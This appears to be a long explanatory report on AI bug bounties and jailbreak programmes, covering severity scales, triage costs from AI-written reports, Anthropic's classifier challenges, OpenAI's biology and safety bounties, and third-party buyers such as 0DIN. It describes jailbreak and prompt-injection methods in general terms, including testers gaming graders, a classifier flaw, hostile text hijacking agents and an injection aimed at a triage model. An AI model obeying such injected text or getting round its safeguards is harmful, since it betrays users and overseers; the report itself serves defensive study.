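Anthropic's draft scale is meant to measure how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic observed that there was no agreed framework for describing the severity of jailbreaks, which made it hard for developers and governments to discuss them in consistent terms. It published the draft on June 30, 2026, while restoring access to Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

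The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures as capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. An ingenious jailbreak that only unlocks help with a free scanning tool would score low, since the attacker gains almost nothing. A short prompt that anyone could find and copy would score high if it unlocked new help with many kinds of attack.

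Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of these companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, partly because they find the impact hard to judge. The draft covers only hacking, so it does not yet apply to the poison recipe. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

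A shared severity scale still leaves open who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. They want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to check, and ideally to let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

### The case for a broader definition

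Cattell and colleagues propose judging reports against what a vendor says its system is for. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Vendors would describe that intent and scope in a model card, a public document about the system. If a company states that its image generator is free of demographic bias, a researcher could submit prompts and pictures to show otherwise. The vendor would check that the examples support the researcher's claim, then decide whether they violate the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data.

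Requiring vendors to state in advance what behaviour they expect answers the complaint about expected behaviour, but it also gives them an incentive to promise very little. One of the paper's example scope statements describes a language model "with no protections", for which prompt injections are out of scope. To limit this, the paper proposes that once enough people use a model for some purpose, that use should come into scope even if the vendor never planned for it. Vendors would also have to give up the final say over their own reports, which the paper acknowledges is a significant change from current practice.

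Longpre and colleagues put more weight on flaws that affect several companies at once. They argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. For *FLARE-AI*, they compared 12 reporting systems, which differed widely in what they accepted and what they asked for; their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to interpret four scopes and write four reports. The researchers' own form accepts every kind of flaw. It first asks a few questions to classify the problem, chooses the remaining questions based on the answers, and can send the finished report to several developers at once.

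The vendors' best argument is that a company can accept a report, study it and improve its model without paying the person who sent it. OpenAI and Google both direct people to other channels for this purpose. Both papers are mainly about getting flaws reported and fixed, so they support wider reporting more strongly than wider payment. But outsiders may not be willing to do difficult work without pay. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute have said that bounties for safeguard bypasses could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

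Companies may also have reasons they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some fear liability, since a record of known dangers could help someone who later sues for negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that this fear has shaped any company's scope. OpenAI never ruled out payment altogether. It told researchers not to submit jailbreaks, but said in the same rules that it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

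## How do the cost of triage and AI-written reports affect scope?

A vendor pays bounties only for reports that qualify, but it pays staff to triage every report. Adding a category to the scope therefore costs money even if nobody finds a qualifying flaw in it. In 2026, AI tools made reports very easy to write, and several vendors responded by accepting fewer kinds of report or lowering their bounties. But the same tools found many real flaws, and a vendor that keeps out bad reports with overly broad restrictions will miss those.

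### What a failed report costs

Rejecting a report can take longer than accepting one, because staff have to work out why the reported attack failed and may have to write to the researcher and try again. If the attack works, they can rate it right away.

The figures in this example are invented. They show a programme in an ordinary month and in a month when AI-written reports flood in.

| | Ordinary month | Flood of AI-written reports |
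|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 600 |
| Share valid | 10% | 4% |
| Valid reports | 20 | 24 |
| Staff time, at 3 hours per report | 600 hours | 1,800 hours |
| Staff time per valid report | 30 hours | 75 hours |
| Triage cost per valid report, at $100 an hour | $3,000 | $7,500 |

In the second month, the company learns about four more flaws than in the first, but it needs twelve full-time staff instead of four. If it can't hire eight more people, the queue grows and the 576 bad reports delay the review of the 24 good ones.

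Excluding a category of flaws saves most of the time staff would spend triaging those reports, because they can close a report once they see what kind of flaw it describes. This makes it tempting to narrow the scope even when the excluded category contains some real flaws.

### Reports of flaws that do not exist

The surge in AI-written reports affected small projects first. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data transfer tool curl, closed its bounty in early 2026 after dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability, according to ITPro. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments for the same reason. According to heise online's *Due to AI*, Nextcloud still fixes valid flaws and credits the people who find them, but ignores reports that the sender has not checked by hand.

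Google narrowed its open-source bug bounty programme. In March 2026, its engineers complained of AI-generated reports that contained invented details or described coding errors with little effect on security. For memory corruption flaws in its two most important groups of projects, Google began to require either a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, or a fix that the project had already accepted. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described this as a refusal of all AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof". In April, Google stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities in its less important projects.

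On October 1, Google's open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, explains that these are bugs in the projects themselves, such as memory errors in code that reads files. Google still pays up to $31,337 for reports about how it builds and ships the software, such as an exposed password for publishing a new version. Reports sent before October are unaffected, and Google may still accept bugs that affect its cloud products through the Cloud programme. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports that Google cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google calls the freeze temporary but has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027.

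GitHub, the code-hosting site Microsoft owns, kept its whole programme open but split it in two. Since July 27, 2026, the public part has paid $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while the invitation-only part has paid $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Previously, anyone could earn $20,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers qualify for the invitation-only part with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2026) also limits how many reports people can send to the public part until they have a good enough record on HackerOne, and newcomers can send up to four.

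The lower awards probably do little to stop bad reports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a critical award. The report is worth $20 on average if the award is $20,000 and $10 if it is $10,000, so the sender makes money either way. The cap of four reports deters senders much more, because they can no longer profit by submitting in bulk.

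### A scope rule that saves triage time

Before the split, GitHub had also explained which problems it considers the user's own responsibility. One is "prompt injection via content the user chose to feed to an AI tool", because, in GitHub's view, the user decided to trust that content. Staff can apply this rule from the report's description, without reproducing the problem.

The reasoning is weak in a common case, when someone asks an AI tool to examine a stranger's code because they don't trust it yet. If the code contains hidden instructions, they can take over the tool despite the user's caution. GitHub does want reports of attacks that affect users who have not actively chosen to trust malicious content. The white-text email could qualify because its recipient never asked for it, although GitHub could reply that the recipient asked the assistant to read their mail.

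### Real flaws, found faster

GitHub says it doesn't object to researchers using AI as long as they check the results, and there is good evidence that checked results can be valuable. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system codenamed MDASH to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Their 59 reports led to 33 CVE numbers and 38 accepted fixes. They also built eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

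One developer did something similar with software written in Rust. In an August 2026 post on Openwall, the developer counted 71 reports to maintainers and 63 findings confirmed by running an attack, including six in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. The developer called confirmation by a running attack "the main quality gate". Both sets of figures come from the people who built the tools, but the accepted fixes are evidence that maintainers agreed with many of the reports.

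Valid reports can overwhelm a project too, because someone has to write the fixes. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, at the end of March. It said the balance between findings and "remediation capacity" had shifted, according to a trade-press article reposted on longform.social, and did not mainly blame junk reports. As a result, Node.js, a platform for running web applications, stopped paying rewards but still accepts reports.

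A vendor with enough engineers has reason to widen the scope or pay less per flaw when valid reports are easy to produce. Google has chosen to pay less for some flaws in its Chrome browser, but it expects to pay more in total across its programmes in 2026 than the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to SecurityWeek. An attack that breaks through all of Chrome's defences can still earn $250,000. Google now prefers short reports that contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This preference is sensible because a model can write a long, confident explanation of a bug that doesn't exist.

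### Microsoft's record year

Microsoft's totals also show that the number of valid reports rose while the average payment fell. Each year runs from July to June. The averages are calculated from the totals, and the 2025–26 figures are slightly low because Microsoft said it paid "over" $20 million.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total awards | $17 million | Over $20 million |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 |
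| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 |
| Average per report | $11,600 | $7,900 |
| Average per researcher | $49,400 | $35,600 |

Microsoft published the payout and researcher figures for the earlier year. The count of 1,469 reports comes from Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*, and the later figures are from eSecurity Planet.

Eligible reports rose by 72%, but total awards rose by only about 18%. The average researcher had slightly more successful reports than the year before (4.5 against 4.3) but earned less because the average award per report fell. The decision to bring all online services into scope by default explains only part of that fall. ITPro attributes more than 300 extra reports and $800,000 in awards to the decision. Without them, the average award per report would still have fallen to about $8,600.

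Microsoft credited AI with part of the increase in submissions, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. AI tools may mostly find less serious flaws, which would explain the lower average, but a change in which products people tested could have had the same effect. The totals also leave out ineligible reports, so outsiders can't tell from the payouts how much triage the record year required. If one report in ten was eligible, Microsoft's staff read about 25,000, and if one in three was, they read about 7,600.

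### Why OpenAI raised its prices

OpenAI instead raised its awards for security flaws in November 2026. The midpoints of its award ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The $100,000 limit was already in place. Bonuses for high-quality reports and returning researchers can add up to $72,000.

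OpenAI may be able to handle more reports because it uses its own models for some of the checking. In what it calls its Defense Factory, engineers use these models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. On November 2, OpenAI also announced plans for an internal "security sprint" with Cathedral, a security firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack its systems alongside OpenAI's staff. A sprint like this brings in outside expertise without opening a queue for public reports, though OpenAI chooses who takes part.

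The higher awards are for conventional security flaws. But OpenAI opened its separate safety programme the same month that Google began tightening its open-source rules, so pressure on triage staff evidently does not force every company to exclude safety issues.

### Safety reports take no technical skill

A safety category is likely to attract even more weak reports than a security one. Anyone can report a harmful answer by typing a question and taking a screenshot, while a researcher reporting a leak between tenants needs two test accounts and some idea of how the service handles requests. Many safety reports will come from honest users who saw something offensive. Other people will ask a model to write a thousand jailbreak attempts, and since the supply of jailbreaks may be unlimited, some of those will work.

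Requiring a working demonstration also filters out fewer bad reports about jailbreaks than about security flaws. A false report of a security flaw fails because the attack doesn't run, but a jailbreak transcript can be genuine and still be worthless. For example, someone can get a poison recipe from a model and submit it in two minutes, but the vendor needs a chemist to judge it.

Suppose a company receives 300 such transcripts a month, each takes three hours to review, and six are useful. The company then spends 150 hours, or $15,000 at the earlier rate, on each useful report. These figures are also invented, but an understaffed security team facing similar ones would have good reason to refuse the category.

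However, the estimate depends on how the company writes its rules. It could accept only universal jailbreaks and automatically test each submission on a fixed set of questions, like the one in OpenAI's biology bounty. If 20 of the 300 submissions pass, including the six that matter, staff spend 60 hours on review instead of 900, or ten hours per useful report. Triage time is therefore a strong argument against paying for any bad answer a user happens to see, but a much weaker one against paying for universal jailbreaks.

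AI-written reports can't be the original reason for the exclusions, because OpenAI and Google both excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties in 2023, well before the surge in these reports in 2026. The surge does give companies a new reason to keep those rules.

### How well the filters work

Inviting researchers is the most reliable way to shorten the queue of reports, but it favours people who have already found the kinds of problems the company pays for. GitHub admits people to its private programme based on their security findings, so a specialist in jailbreaks or bias would have no obvious way in.

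Reputation thresholds still let newcomers submit reports, but they make researchers cautious when the rules are unclear. GitHub warns that a report in an excluded category may lower the sender's HackerOne score. Someone who finds an unusual prompt injection and can't tell whether GitHub will call it the user's responsibility therefore risks a lower score by reporting it. People who send junk reports have less to lose if they can open another account.

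Requiring a reproduction is fairer because staff judge the report and not who sent it. In the invented example of 600 reports, suppose 400 have no working demonstration and staff can close each in 15 minutes. Triage time falls from 1,800 hours to 700, and the company loses no valid reports if all 24 include a demonstration. Microsoft uses the same incentive when it pays a tenth of the award for an incomplete report. But a strict rule misses attacks that work only occasionally. Google's alternative, a patch accepted by the project, leaves some of the checking to the project's maintainers. Nextcloud's request for screenshots is weaker because screenshots are easy to fake.

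Automated triage could help most with volume. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million for AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort reports, according to daily.dev. A model can rerun an attack hundreds of times at little cost, which makes it particularly useful for checking jailbreak reports. It is less suited to deciding whether a new kind of harm matters. It also has to read text from strangers seeking a payout, and a report could contain a prompt injection telling the model to approve it.

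Any of these filters will sometimes reject a valid report, which can also do harm. A bug hunter using the name Nightmare Eclipse published working attacks on unpatched flaws after accusing Microsoft of mishandling reports and withholding bounties, according to eSecurity Planet. Microsoft's customers were exposed to the attacks whether or not the accusation was fair.

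## What happens when companies do pay for safety flaws?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks, and they keep triage manageable by having selected testers attack a named model with a fixed set of forbidden questions. Testers earn the full reward only for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on every question. Anthropic's published results show that paid testers found a few universal jailbreaks and that the company redesigned its safeguards in response. OpenAI's announcements include no results. Both companies pay for jailbreaks almost only when the subject is weapons, so researchers who find bias or everyday harms still have few places to sell their reports.

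### How to score a universal jailbreak

The company first writes the forbidden questions, perhaps ten about biological weapons, and names the model or safeguard that testers should attack. It then sets a pass mark for the answers, chooses the participants and usually sets a deadline. A tester who gets one alarming answer on another subject earns nothing, and staff don't have to debate how alarming it was.

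The pass mark is the hardest part, since few security staff can tell a good weapons answer from a bad one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic automated the grading. A model without safeguards answered each question, and a language model turned those answers into a checklist of key details. A grading model then counted how many of those details appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

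Anthropic asks for a whole set of answers because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is only 0.6%. This reasoning works for a long technical project, but less well when one answer is enough to do harm, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user.

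The highest-scoring testers mostly exploited the checklist grading, for instance by producing very long answers that picked up points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest.

Even an imperfect test gives the company and the hacker something to check. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied it, saying that Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals but had not got past the separate systems that block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic also said the genuine answers contained only public information. The two had never agreed on a set of questions or a pass mark, so they were partly arguing about what "jailbreak" means.

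### Anthropic's tests of 2024 and early 2025

In August 2024, Anthropic began paying people to attack safeguards it had not yet released. It already had an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models. The new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that read the user's prompt and the main model's answer and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

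About 800 people applied through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and 183 actively took part. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours and sent in 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none passed on more than five.

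Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it scaled the rewards to the number of questions answered. That is about $20 per hour of testing, which is poor pay for skilled work, although the estimate of hours is rough and could be too high.

The result was also less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it as an assistant. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. The mistake let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. The safety bounty had therefore found an ordinary software bug, which engineers can fix in much the same way as a missing permission check.

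In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, at first without a prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a critic who accused the company of having the community "do your work for you with no reward". Two days after the opening, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first person to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

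According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. None passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

An open contest produced a universal jailbreak in a week, while invited testers had failed to find one in two months. This is weak evidence for open contests, because the two groups faced different questions and the earlier prototype was very strict. The contest was also easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a novice trying to build a weapon would struggle to judge. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could watch for repeated attempts and update them.

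Rewards for the two tests totaled $150,000, less than a tenth of what Microsoft paid in the first Zero Day Quest. Staff time and computing would add to that, but a company can offer money for jailbreaks without the unlimited costs that Google's argument about an infinite supply might suggest.

### Later rounds and a redesigned safeguard

Anthropic raised its maximum bounty to $25,000 in May 2025 for a test of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the round ended, participants moved on to the newly released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The maximum later rose to $35,000.

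*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the safeguards that paid testers attacked. It defines a flaw as "high-risk" if one attack succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

| Version of the safeguards | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Attacks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checks answers separately from prompts | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
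| Checks each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper version with two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

One of the older system's classifiers judged answers without seeing the prompt, so it could miss answers that looked harmless out of context, and testers learned to exploit this. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. Engineers then made the system more efficient, and the production version adds 3.5% as much computation as the older one did. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

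This sequence is the best evidence that paying for jailbreaks can lead to a fix. OpenAI's original objection, that safety flaws are not discrete bugs, was partly true here, because Anthropic could not patch the attacks one by one. But the reports pointed to a shared cause that engineers could change.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Testers found eight high-risk flaws in the three newer versions over 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. But the differences among the newer versions may be luck. Testers found one flaw in the production version in 198,000 queries, and at the two-stage version's rate they would have found one or two. Anthropic also changed the test along the way by replacing four of the eight questions, showing testers sample questions with their checklists, and shifting money from partial successes towards universal ones.

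The time needed to find flaws also did not rise steadily. Attacks that passed on all eight questions took testers an average of 27 hours to find against the older system, and the only such attack against its successor took 100 hours. But high-risk flaws took an average of 33 hours to find in the two-stage version, and the only one in the production version took 30.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if nobody wins a bounty round. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. OpenAI has had a similar experience in cybersecurity, where, according to the security company Penligent, Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6. Bounties therefore seem to work best alongside specialists whom a company or government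 pays for their time.

Anthropic's bounty now runs continuously, and its questions cover only biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets awards on a sliding scale based on detail and accuracy, and gives accepted testers free access to a model with the latest classifiers. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, but the announcement mentions no reward.

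The draft severity scale that Anthropic published with that programme would grade jailbreaks instead of passing or failing them. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would score zero. Otherwise, staff would add up its scores on the scale's four measures, and could then raise the total but not lower it. A company could tie payouts to such a scale, as many already do with CVSS, and so pay something for a narrow jailbreak that unlocks one very dangerous ability.

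### OpenAI's private biology campaigns

OpenAI's campaigns follow nearly the same design.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not stated | $50,000 |

The campaigns began with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions in a new chat. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Applicants had to describe their record and submit a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a list of those it already trusted. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same rewards but required that the prompt not trigger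 OpenAI's moderation.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional campaigns into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward. The new reward is still less than a third of OpenAI's top security award with bonuses.

OpenAI did not disclose in its July announcement whether anybody had won the earlier prizes. It may have raised the reward to attract better testers because nobody had won, or to get more such findings because several people had. These explanations have very different implications for the safety of the models, and outsiders can't tell from the size of the reward which is right.

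### OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty

The programme OpenAI opened in March 2026 is broader than the biology campaigns but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI lists three areas of interest.

The largest category is the behaviour of agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. It includes attacks in which a stranger's text takes over someone's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also includes agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". Tests that involve outside tools must also follow the tool owners' rules.

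The second area is OpenAI's proprietary information, including answers that reveal confidential details about how its models reason. The third is account integrity, which includes ways to get around a ban or the controls on automated sign-ups.

Much of this has a close equivalent in programmes that don't use the word "safety":

| What OpenAI pays for | Closest equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A stranger's text takes over an agent | Inference manipulation at Microsoft, rogue actions at Google |
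| An agent misbehaves on OpenAI's website at scale | Large-scale abuse at Google |
| An agent takes some other harmful action | No clear equivalent |
| An answer reveals proprietary information | Information disclosure or model theft |
| A user evades a ban or bot controls | Large-scale abuse at Google |

Only the third row looks like a new kind of flaw, and even that is uncertain. Suppose an agent asked to delete old newsletters also deletes a year of invoices. This is a harmful action by an agent, and OpenAI's announcement does not require an attacker in such cases. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes a general condition that an attacker must be able to abuse the flaw to cause material harm. Read literally, that condition excludes this case, because the agent made a mistake without an attacker. OpenAI would have to say which reading is right.

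Of the four reports about the office assistant, only the hidden instruction in the white-text email fits this programme, if it works often enough. The leak between tenants belongs in OpenAI's security programme. The other two don't fit because the poison recipe is a jailbreak and the invented contract date involves no attack or action.

The programme still makes a practical difference. A strict security team could reject a report about evading bans for lack of impact, because the researcher has not accessed anyone else's data. OpenAI's safety and security teams also triage reports together and can pass them between the two programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one does not have to start again.

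OpenAI's case-by-case awards for unlisted flaws could cover some serious failures that nobody had thought to list. They probably won't cover bias or chronic inaccuracy, because they require a discrete remedy, and the only way to fix those problems may be to retrain the model. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the programme exists to reward "bug fixes" and cannot pay for general product improvements.

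### Buyers who did not build the model

A researcher can also sell a jailbreak to somebody other than the model's developer. 0DIN, a bounty that Mozilla runs for generative AI, accepts reports about models from more than a dozen companies. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets these prices:

| Type of flaw | Price |
|---|---|
| Revealing a model's weights or design | $15,000 |
| Planting harmful or misleading content in what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
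| Escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Getting restricted content past a model's safeguards | $500 to $1,000 |
| Revealing a model's hidden instructions | $100 |

The list includes Copilot, so a jailbreak that earns nothing from Microsoft could earn up to $1,000 from Mozilla. Some of the list's exclusions look like a response to oversupply. For example, 0DIN does not pay for jailbreaks of Claude about illicit substances, and for some other models it also excludes copyright violations. The $100 price for hidden instructions does not seem to apply to anything, because 0DIN marks that category as not applicable for every model it lists.

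Mozilla cannot repair Copilot or Claude, but its payments buy a catalogue of working jailbreaks, which 0DIN runs against each new model. According to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 ended before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum.

The drop is large, but the catalogue contains only known methods. Anthropic may have become better at blocking those without making new ones equally hard to find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The 11 successes are compatible with that report because a method that works on one forbidden request can fail on another.

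Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests instead of a standing bounty. On October 20, 2026, it relaunched its Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the first new competition, which offered $300,000. Contestants attack agents inside simulated environments, so a successful attack can't hurt anyone.

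The money was for indirect prompt injection, which many conventional bounties already accept. Gray Swan's first competition, in September 2024, targeted chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break, and attacks on agents take more technical skill. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. If a vendor waits too long to pay for it, the good testers may be busy elsewhere.

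### Do the fixes last?

A company can act quickly on a safety flaw when it has to. In June 2026, a jailbreak reported by Amazon's researchers, outside any bounty program, took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The fix made the product less useful, because the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The danger may have been small, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws without Fable 5's help. If a vendor reacted this way to every jailbreak, its product could become safe but frustrating to use, which is a good reason to rate severity before deciding on a fix.

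Other reports seem to have had less effect. On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) covered a complaint by a researcher who, with colleagues from the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, had described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about it. This is one person's account, but a company that pays for universal jailbreaks in biology has made no promise about other kinds, and researchers can infer little from a well-funded bounty in one area about how the company will treat them in another.

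### Secrecy and selection

Testers sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreement for the ChatGPT Agent campaign covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

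Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. If the forbidden questions leaked, a company could no longer use them as a test, and a published jailbreak might help somebody build a weapon before the fix was ready. But these reasons are much weaker once the flaw is fixed. Microsoft lets researchers publish detailed attack code 30 days after it repairs a conventional flaw. Under Anthropic's terms, a tester who found that a jailbreak also worked on a rival's model could not warn the rival without asking Anthropic first.

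Secrecy also lets the company decide which evidence to publish. Anthropic has handled this fairly well by publishing the number of testers, queries and flaws and admitting that its graders made mistakes. It did so voluntarily, as these programmes do not require a company to report bad results.

A company that chooses the participants keeps out junk reports and lowers the risk of teaching an attacker something useful, but it also assumes that it can recognise a good tester. According to Kahn, the best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. That lawyer might have struggled to get onto OpenAI's list of trusted biology testers. Anthropic's 2024 programme admitted some motivated newcomers along with the professors and contractors, which seems a sensible compromise.

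### Bias, deception and everyday harm

The most serious objection to these programmes is that they cover so little. Anthropic's August 2024 announcement named several kinds of weapon as well as cybersecurity, but its standing offer covers only biology. No programme at Anthropic or OpenAI pays for reports of a model that treats people unfairly, deceives its user without any attacker involved, or gives dangerous medical advice. The problems in the AI Incident Database are much more like these than like the flaws the companies pay for.

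Two of the richest companies in the industry pay for safety flaws involving biological weapons but no other kind. They can reasonably argue that a biological weapon could kill far more people than a biased answer, which explains why weapons come first but not why they are the only category. The more likely reason is that reviewers can use a checklist to judge answers to a weapons question but have no checklist for fairness.

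Twitter showed in 2021 that, with preparation, a company can pay for reports of bias. It cropped photographs with an algorithm that guessed where people would look first, and users had complained that it favoured white faces. Twitter's own researchers had tested the algorithm and found some bias. That summer, the company released the code and held a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with a top prize of $3,500. Judges scored entries on the kind of harm, how serious it was and how many people it could affect.

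Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by generating artificial faces and altering them a little at a time, which showed that the algorithm tended to prefer faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Both findings describe a pattern across many images, and Google considers reward programmes badly suited to collecting that sort of evidence.

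Twitter's bias contest had advantages that a chatbot bounty would lack. Entrants could run the image-cropping algorithm on their own computers as often as they liked, and it gave every part of an image a numerical score, so bias was easy to measure. Twitter had also begun to phase out automatic cropping before the contest started, so bad findings would do the company less harm. Twitter dismissed most of the team responsible for the contest in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and the bias bounty never became a regular programme.

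## Where do excluded findings go, and what protects those who report them?

Researchers who find a jailbreak or another excluded flaw can still report it, but without pay. Most channels do not guarantee a reply, and few pass the report on to every company affected. These researchers may have less legal protection than people who report ordinary security flaws, because many companies offer a safe harbour only for research their rules cover. EU and US laws now require companies to report some serious incidents, but these laws rarely apply to a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone.

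### One jailbreak, four companies

Suppose the researcher who obtained the poison recipe tries the same role play on three other companies' assistants, and it works on all of them. None of the four companies pays for the finding, but the researcher has several other options.

| Channel | Who sees the report | Must anyone answer? | Do the other companies learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button in the product | One company | No | Not by default |
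| Safety email address or form | One company | Usually not | Only if the researcher writes to each |
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, the companies it contacts, and later the public | The companies need not | Yes, if CERT/CC takes the case |
| AI Incident Database | Its editors, then the public | No | Only if they read it |
| Publication | Everyone, including attackers | No | Only if they notice |

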